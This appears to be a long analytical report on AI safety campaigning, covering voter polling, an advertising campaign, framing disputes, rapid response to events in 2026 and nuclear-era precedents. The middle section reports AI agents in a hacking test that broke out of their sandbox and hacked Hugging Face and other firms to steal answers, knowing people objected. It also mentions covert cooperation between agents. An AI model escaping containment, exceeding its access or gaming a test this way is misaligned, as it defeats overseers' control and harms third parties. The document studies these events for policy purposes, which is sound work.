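- **Corporate power:** Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI as one more advantage for the elite in an economy already rigged against ordinary people.

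### What the Pro-Human poll measured

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll with the Pro-Human Declaration and reported the full results in *AI Principles* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Different percentages circulate for the same idea because the poll asked about the principles in three ways.

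Voters first chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, one statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and called for human control, protection of children and accountable companies. The other called for fast progress, few rules and leaving decisions to markets. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%. The results were 77% to 11% on human control alone and 69% to 16% on concentrated power.

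Survey respondents then saw the principles one at a time and said whether they agreed with each. Finally, they had to choose between two principles, and the results show the share of these contests that each principle won.

| Principle | Agreed when it stood alone | Contests won against other principles |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 70% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% | 69% |
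| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 83% | 60% |
| Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children | 77% | 60% |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% | 43% |
| AI companies must not have undue influence over their own rules | 72% | 33% |
| Society should share AI's benefits broadly | 67% | 33% |

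FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), calls human control the most popular principle, with 83%, and child protection the second, with 77%. That order comes from the contests, but the percentages come from the agreement question. By agreement alone, the most popular principle was that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI, with 85%. The Declaration's web page also mixes the methods. Its 73% for protecting children from manipulative AI comes from a paired statement that also covered family, friends, faith and labels on AI content, while its 69% for prohibiting superintelligence comes from the agreement question.

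The ban on superintelligence came 26th out of 33 in the contests. Losing a contest shows only that people cared more about the alternative, not that they opposed the principle. But 24% of respondents were unsure about the ban even when asked about it alone, perhaps because the question didn't define superintelligence.

### Why agreement overstates support for a law

A person who agrees with a statement in a survey hears no objections to it, gives up nothing and is offered no milder alternative. Many people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Legislators debating a bill face organised opposition and trade-offs, and can usually choose a weaker version.

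FLI's poll accidentally showed how easily these answers shift. FLI asked respondents twice, in identical words, whether AI companies must be honest about what their systems can do. The first time, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. When the question came up again 26 questions later, agreement had fallen to 76% and disagreement had risen to 11%. Tiredness or the surrounding questions probably made the difference.

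The paired statements are a better guide because they give people something to disagree with, but FLI wrote both sides. Its version of the case for fast development never mentions competition with China, which opponents of regulation raise constantly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China, and that very few want to stop development completely. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times.

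People still support mandatory safety standards when they hear about a drawback or an alternative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed AI down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that US voters chose required safeguards over both no regulation and a ban. The institute is an advocacy group, but this result is more credible because it is awkward for advocates of a ban.

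Stronger measures get less support. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down. A group seeking a ban on superintelligence can't assume that the 69% who agreed with FLI's statement would support a bill.

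### Support and salience

Voters can support a policy and still ignore it when they choose a candidate, so pollsters need a separate question to measure salience, or how much an issue matters to someone's vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Because people could name several issues, the share who would vote mainly on AI was likely far below 35%.

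Voters who had to choose a single issue in November's exit polls put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). But Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports on Blue Rose polling in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. In Seismic's 2025 survey, the public in five countries had ranked AI below climate change. The two surveys are too different to show how much AI has risen, but it has probably become more important to American voters.

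Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy, whatever the polls say. Blue Rose's findings suggest that campaigners could raise the salience of AI by connecting it with the cost of living. In its polling, 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. But a vote won this way might be for help with bills or retraining and have little to do with dangerous AI.

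### Protect What's Human

FLI announced Protect What's Human, its largest advertising campaign of the year, on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI spent $5.8 million on all its media and outreach in 2025. About 30 million people live in the five states, so the full $8 million would be roughly 27 cents per resident.

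FLI planned to spend an initial six- or seven-figure sum in each state, several of which were considering new AI laws. All five states were also electing a US senator that November, though as a charity FLI could not tell people how to vote.

The advertisements focus on work and family. They praise the "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and argue that no machine can feel proud of its labour or give a child a moral upbringing. Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother, gave a statement about AI entering children's lives without their parents' knowledge. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, spoke about lost jobs and damage to young minds, and called the campaign "pro-human" rather than anti-technology. Neither mentioned extinction or superintelligence, and the campaign asked for "commonsense" safety rules without naming a bill.

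These themes match what Seismic's test participants found most compelling. That makes the campaign a reasonable bet, but the ranking doesn't measure what the advertisements achieved. FLI's announcement says that large majorities in the five states already supported regulation, so the campaign had more to gain from making people care more about the issue than from changing their minds. It set no target for either. FLI could have measured the effect by advertising in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then surveying both groups and counting calls to legislators from each.

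### The dispute over framing

FLI openly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence but chose to advertise about jobs and children. Campaigners disagree about whether this is good strategy.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for leading with everyday harms. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They expect that concern about jobs and children will make AI politically important, and that politicians will then adopt structural measures that also reduce the larger risks.

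The last step is the weakest. Parents might be satisfied with a law on companion chatbots, and workers with money for retraining. Neither would affect a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. This is the main objection from those who prefer to talk about extinction directly, as ControlAI does. The Existential Risk Observatory's results give it some support, and their author thinks there is probably no majority yet for laws aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to job loss. If so, support built on other harms may not carry over to those laws.

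Some evidence also supports the direct approach. Strangers usually wanted to hear more after Jeffrey Ladish's blunt opening line. The Observatory reports that people who already know of the risk often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, though people who favor strict regulation may be more inclined to notice the risk. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, which would be unlikely if most people refused to think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues called the danger abstract before the summer's hacking gave the public a real example of AI agents escaping control.

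The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, and that the videos it backs don't always mention them. Campaigners can sincerely care about both protecting children and preventing extinction, and FLI supports laws on both. But someone who joined to protect children may feel misled on learning that the organisers' main fear is human extinction, and opponents will encourage that feeling.

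"Human control" may be the most promising middle course. It won more contests than any other principle in FLI's poll, and it covers both escaped AI agents and manipulative chatbots. It leads fairly naturally to demands such as shutdown mechanisms and independent review before development. But the phrase is vague enough that a company could claim to meet it with an off-switch it has never tested.

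A message test could settle much of this. Researchers could give four groups a message about jobs, children, human control or extinction, give a fifth group no message, and ask everyone whether they would support independent review before a company trains a powerful model. They would ask again a month later. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people rated AI's harms, but not whether they would support a law. With 9,800 people in each group, the test would need 49,000 people. At an assumed $3 per person, the first round would cost about $150,000, less than 2% of what FLI was prepared to spend on its advertisements.

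## Responding within days to a news event

A message test can help a campaign decide what to say, but reporters and politicians may want to hear it only after something has happened. Rapid response means preparing so that the campaign can comment on an event, and connect its demand to it, within hours or days. AI safety groups had several chances to do this in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### Policy windows and focusing events

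The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments tend to act when they recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and face a favourable political mood at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows usually close quickly, and advocates can rarely open them, so they keep a proposal ready and wait.

Focusing events, which Thomas Birkland studied, often open these windows. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, as they did with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Such an event helps groups that want change, because they no longer have to prove that the problem exists. Groups that prefer the status quo try to explain the event away.

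People can use the same event to argue for very different remedies, so a campaign that takes two weeks to comment leaves others to explain the event in support of theirs. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the attack a "warning shot" and urged the US government to act. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it proof that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

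### What a campaign needs in place

Someone has to watch for news, including company disclosures and researchers' social media posts. The campaign then needs a short, agreed note that separates confirmed facts from allegations, so that partners don't contradict one another. Climate scientists who study extreme weather events within days save time in a similar way, by settling their methods beforehand.

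Reporters also need somebody to interview that day. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, wrote that journalists and politicians want to talk about AI risk but know they lack technical knowledge. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes advises emailing or phoning them unprompted to offer a briefing, and says this works surprisingly often. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was available for interviews when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Kokotajlo explained to NPR how AI might take over, and his interview on Joe Rogan's podcast came out on the day of the resignation.

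A campaign should have its demand ready before the event. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* used Coxon's resignation to argue that voluntary slowdowns were not enough and that Congress had failed to pass federal safeguards. Fournes called for President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and for Andy Burnham to announce that Britain would host a summit on such a treaty.

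Finally, a joint text needs partners who can approve it quickly. Twenty organisations signed a letter to the Senate within eight days of Coxon's post. No union or church signed it, although both had been central to the Pro-Human Declaration. Their reasons are not public, but organisations that must consult members or governing bodies are bound to struggle with such a short timetable.

### From Hugging Face to the Senate

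| Date in 2026 | What happened | What campaign groups did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an autonomous cyberattack | Nothing beforehand |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | ARI called for government action |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter | Publicised it |
| 8 September | Coxon resigned, and his colleague Evan Hubinger backed his warning | Some may have known in advance |
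| 9–10 September | US and British politicians responded | Gave interviews |
| 12–13 September | Heads of three AI companies favoured a slowdown | No known part |
| 14–15 September | Trump dismissed the industry's warnings | PauseAI appealed for volunteers; the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its assembly in Washington |
| 16 September | Senate leaders received a joint letter | Twenty organisations signed |
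| 3 October | YouTubers launched Team Human | The Center for AI Safety supported it |

The Hugging Face attack began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had removed the safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and confined both to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. In one exercise, instead of solving the problem, the models broke out of the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI took several days to notice the escape. The models also got into other companies, including Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

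Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. The damage in all these cases seems to have been limited, but the agents' behaviour was more worrying. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026) reports that transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show the agents understood people did not want them to do this and went ahead. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its disclosure that it had asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

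This comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. By 4 August, House members had already introduced relevant bills: the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), its 1,134 initial signatories all worked for companies building frontier models and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its rivals would pull ahead. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would let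 companies and countries slow automated AI research together.

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, went much further on 8 September. He wrote in a series of posts on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030. Judging by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after that post that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

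Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, was calling the risk "scary as hell". It also reports that a former Treasury minister in Britain wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence and that a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on, according to the same report. The following Tuesday, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

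### The letter of 16 September

The joint letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, was addressed to the Senate's two party leaders and its other members. It opened with the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", without naming Coxon or any company. The signatories then made three main demands:

- **Standards:** The government, not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
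- **Testing:** Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and this should be compulsory. The letter called for more examination before companies deploy models internally as well as before public release.
- **State laws:** Congress should set a strong minimum and let states go further.

The demand for testing is broader than the Humans First letter of May, which covered only public release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased.

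The signatories included safety groups such as FLI, Encode, Humans in Control and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media also signed, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Demand Progress's political arm signed beside ARI, Encode and FLI, none of which had joined Demand Progress's own letter against preemption in June. The summer's events may have brought these groups back together, but the text also helped, because it combined a request to Congress for a federal law on catastrophic risk, which the safety groups wanted, with protection for state laws, which Demand Progress had been defending for more than a year.

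The five people who signed as individuals were Kokotajlo, the New York legislator Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Girish Sastry of Guidelight, and Alexander Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and publicly supported Coxon's account.

The letter did not demand a pause, a treaty or a ban on superintelligence, although several signatories wanted at least one of these. PauseAI and ControlAI did not sign. Senators could turn the letter's demands into a bill, but the demands would not by themselves slow AI development, the remedy Coxon's warning most obviously suggested.

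### What advocates had prepared

Campaigners did not cause the Hugging Face attack, which the company detected without them, but they could explain it at once because they had spent years describing how AI might escape control. The demand about state laws came almost unchanged from the June letter, and most of the organisations had signed texts together before. FLI's Washington assembly on 15 September must have taken much longer than a week to organise, and it happened to fall when reporters were already writing about the subject.

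Accounts differ on how far advocates prepared for Coxon's resignation. Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that safety non-profits had worked with him to win favourable regulation. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons but that the decision was his own.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes a middle position. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal before posting, and Lambert suspects Coxon also told advocacy groups, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. Lambert calls this normal practice and finds no sign of a mass political campaign. His account is plausible, though he is guessing about the advocacy groups. The exclusive explains why a major newspaper had the story on the first day, but not why the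 response was so large, since campaigners had promoted earlier warnings in similar ways with far smaller results. Coxon said nobody could have manufactured the response.

Some people and organizations benefited because they had something ready to offer. Nate Soares of MIRI heard from his publisher that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, which is normally funded by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one for $40,000.

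### Why Coxon's post travelled so far

Insiders had given similar warnings before, but far fewer people saw them. Lichtenberg (2026) compared three of the insiders' posts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who resigned | When | Central complaint | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
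| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's view count was at least 16 times Leike's and about 100 times Sharma's. It later passed 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. The counts cover different periods and can include repeat views by the same person, but neither problem could produce a gap this large.

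**Prior incidents** are the most obvious explanation. When NPR's presenter asked what had changed after years of such warnings, the reporter cited the escaped agents. Leike and Sharma had resigned before anyone outside the companies knew of such escapes, whereas Coxon could point to them. But the employees' letter, with over a thousand names on it, came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure and caused far less alarm. Coxon's readers did know more than the letter's had, because the Center for AI Safety had covered the agents' covert cooperation on 18 August and two new technical reports on 1 September. The incidents were probably necessary for the response, but they weren't enough on their own.

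**Confirmation from colleagues** was also new. Anthropic could not easily dismiss Coxon as a junior employee with a grievance once its head of alignment science had agreed with him. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views, and the post it quoted from Coxon's thread had 24.1 million. Hubinger replied too early to have been responding mainly to the post's fame, but many later supporters may have been, since it is easier to speak up after others have.

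Hostility to data centres had meanwhile made Americans more suspicious of the industry. Lichtenberg notes that three trackers found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. This explains the difference between Sharma and Coxon fairly well, but it doesn't explain what happened in between as well. The documentary *The AI Doc* came out in March, when opinion had already turned, but it had less impact than its director, Daniel Roher, had expected. Many Americans also already feared extinction. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Dislike of data centres may have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but they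 had already been willing for months.

The last of Lichtenberg's explanations is an **availability cascade**, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. The week fit this pattern well. The singer Sheryl Crow and the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel took up the subject, and views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. A church worker in Miami told the pastor, Christopher Benek, that this felt "next level because it's everywhere in the press now". A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was right. The theory also explains how attention grew better than why this post started a cascade and Sharma's did not, and part of that difference may be luck with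 X's recommendations.

The wording probably mattered too. Leike complained about a company's priorities. Sharma wrote two footnoted pages about "interconnected crises" and planned to study poetry, Tech Brew (2026) reported. Coxon named a danger and a date in one sentence that was easy to repeat. He had also given up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to Axios. That made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

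There is only one such case, so nobody can measure how much each factor contributed. The incidents, the blunt wording and the early support from colleagues seem to best explain how the alarm started, and the cascade seems to best explain how it grew. Campaigners controlled almost none of this, but they can help a future whistleblower write plainly and find colleagues willing to confirm the account.

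### Errors and overclaiming

Fast coverage contained mistakes that a campaign could easily repeat. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff behind "Pacing the Frontier" had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) made clear that they had instead asked for the means to slow it if that became necessary. If a campaign repeated CNN's version, opponents could accuse it of misrepresenting the employees.

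Accounts of the resignation differed even on basic details. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) misreported 100 million views as 100 million people. It correctly dated the resignation to Tuesday 8 September, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) dated it to Monday, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter dated it to 9 September.

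Advocates also overstated their claims. Public Citizen declared that AI companies had covered up security incidents, but NPR reported only that independent researchers alleged escapes that OpenAI had not disclosed. The Senate letter was more careful, stating that companies had "not been fully transparent". But it also stated that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks, a strong conclusion to draw from incidents that did limited damage.

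Hurrying also disrupts an organisation's other work. Fournes told people in AI safety to drop everything and spend the next few days on journalists, politicians and protests, because the chance might not come again. But he wrote that PauseAI lacked the capacity for all the work, and most of it could not lead to a quick decision. Understanding AI judged his main demand, a global treaty, unlikely in the short term. A group can recover from stopping its other projects for a week, but it would struggle if it did this after every incident.

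### "Hoax", "made up" and the lack of new evidence

Abraham and Kalia (2026) report in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* that President Trump called the AI industry's appeal for regulation a "hoax". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the safety fears were "made up" and saw no need for a slowdown. Chinese officials spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described a slowdown as a way to contain China. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter because Nvidia sells the chips that frontier companies use. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Nvidia had also recently bought Hugging Face for $13 billion.

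The critics' better argument is that Coxon revealed nothing. Tom's Hardware points out that he released no documents or data and identified no actual harm or specific means of attack. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would do so under pressure.

Coxon's supporters can fairly answer that his main claim was about what people at the companies believe, and that several of those people confirmed it under their own names. Their statements are good evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence about the danger. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere, but he also thinks staff at frontier companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers extinction too unlikely to discuss, though he takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously and thinks the companies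 supervise their models too loosely. Nobody has shown that self-improving AI would lead to the outcome Coxon fears. The case for acting therefore rests more on the escaped agents, which both companies admit to, than on Coxon's resignation.

Some critics go further and suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have often dismissed such warnings as a way to advertise powerful products or attract regulation that suits the biggest companies. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Reporters at Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all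 humans*, concluded that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Interviews like these are evidence against a marketing stunt, since frightened staff rarely help a company sell shares, but executives may still have found the fear useful.

### How long attention lasted

Interest stayed high for at least two weeks. A four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that most Americans had followed the news about a slowdown and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, according to The Straits Times. New events kept the subject in the news. Two days after Coxon's post, Anthropic announced that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports. The company heads expressed support for a slowdown that weekend.

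Opinion moved much less than attention. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll sampled 1,277 people, and if August's sample was about the same size, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points. Opinion has changed more over a longer period, but not among conservatives. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

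Voters were still worried about AI in November, among other concerns. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cites another poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named the cost of living, corruption, immigration enforcement or the war with Iran. These figures don't show how many voters still had Coxon's warning in mind. By late October, the Center's newsletter was leading with fears of a wave of AI-driven hacking.

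In Kingdon's terms, advocates had a recognised problem and several proposals in September, but the politics did not favour a law. The president was opposed, and the House had just begun a seven-week recess. In mid-October, four policy experts in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) thought the elections were unlikely to produce major federal AI legislation, though they might change how both parties approached the subject. One expert, Joel Thayer, said that voters would care more about whether they could afford eggs than about AI.

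## Lessons from campaigns on nuclear weapons and nuclear power

AI safety campaigners often draw on nuclear history. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a global risk, and Team Human wants a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Historians have had decades to work out what the nuclear campaigns achieved, while AI campaigns are too recent to assess in this way. But studying only the nuclear campaigns that succeeded can make protest look more powerful than it was.

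### How to compare campaigns

Comparing the campaigns fairly means asking the same questions about each one: who joined it, how it reached the public, which events it used, and what changed afterwards. It also means including failures and considering what else could have caused the change, such as rising costs or a new leader.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) examines six technologies that governments or institutions held back after protests. It responds to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who doubts that anyone can hold back a general-purpose technology for long. Harrison considers electricity and the printing press poor comparisons for AI because individual inventors developed them, whereas a few huge companies build frontier AI while the US and China compete. Harrison therefore looked for cases that resemble AI in the forces behind the technology (who develops it,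 and how much profit, military strength or public benefit it brings) and in the reasons for restraint (whether people fear a catastrophe, and whether a "warning shot" has already shown the danger).

The table gives Harrison's estimates of how many percentage points the protests added to the probability of each result.

| Technology | Result | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Cancellation of the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
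| | Cancellation of the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Reagan's move towards the Nuclear Freeze campaign | 20–40 |
| | The treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| | Kazakhstan gives up its weapons | 5–15 |
| | Sweden abandons its weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Tighter British emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out | 10–30 |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | National bans in the 1970s | 5–25 |
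| | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe's halt on new approvals | 30–50 |

These are informed guesses. Harrison disclosed having spent two to four hours on each case and having taken part in AI protests. Harrison changed the definition after one reader, Jobst Heitzig, noticed that the original calculation exaggerated the protests' effect by treating each result as certain once the protests had happened. Another reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than any of these industries did.

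The larger problem is that Harrison picked cases in which restraint happened and protest might have helped, so the study can't show how often protest works. It also doesn't assess whether the protesters were right about the danger. Even so, both estimates for international agreements are low, which matters for AI because PauseAI, ControlAI and Team Human want an international agreement.

### Baby teeth and the 1963 test ban

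In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto signed by ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, who signed it shortly before his death. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that nuclear war might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Like the 2023 statement on AI, it relied on the fame of its signatories and contained no proposal that a legislature could vote on. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957.

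American peace activists founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The group soon concentrated on a narrower demand, an end to nuclear testing. It bought newspaper advertisements, including one in 1962 with Benjamin Spock, the best-known pediatrician in the country.

From late 1958, scientists and citizens in St. Louis involved families directly by asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth, which a laboratory tested for strontium-90. This radioactive substance fell from the clouds of nuclear tests on to pasture, passed into milk and collected in growing bones and teeth. The project received about 300,000 teeth over some twelve years. Early results, published in 1961, showed that levels had risen as testing increased. Parents no longer had to take a physicist's word for the danger, and each family that sent a tooth had a reason to follow the results. AI campaigners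 have no equivalent for loss of control, which leaves no physical trace that parents could collect.

In August 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Campaigners had made fallout a political problem, but other factors also helped. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and governments could detect above-ground tests from a distance. They could not reliably detect underground tests. Talks on a complete ban had broken down because the US insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three, according to an account published by Macmillan.

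The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear testing legal, and the US continued testing that way. The treaty addressed the harm that worried parents most, radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued. AI campaigners who recruit people through concerns about chatbots or electricity bills run the same risk, because governments could address those concerns and leave the wider dangers of AI in place.

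### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg learned about the failed talks while working at a peace research institute in Stockholm, and wondered why the two sides had not settled on five inspections. In December 1979 she took a similarly even-handed idea to a meeting of American peace groups, which wanted the US to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop.

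Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked the US and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral", according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Making it bilateral took away the easiest objection, that America would disarm while its enemy did not. AI campaigners who ask for a joint slowdown with China are trying to do the same.

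Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large membership organisations, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics only after that. Activists in western Massachusetts moved faster and put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day, early evidence that it appealed beyond the left. The campaign then turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up its headquarters in St. Louis, to look less like a project of the coastal left.

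In much of New England, residents govern their towns through open meetings, so a few local people could force a debate and a vote. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the nuclear freeze. Facing South (1982) counted 446 town meetings, 276 city councils and 17 state legislatures that had backed it by that September. Each vote gave a local newspaper a story and showed a member of Congress where constituents stood, even though it had no power over missiles.

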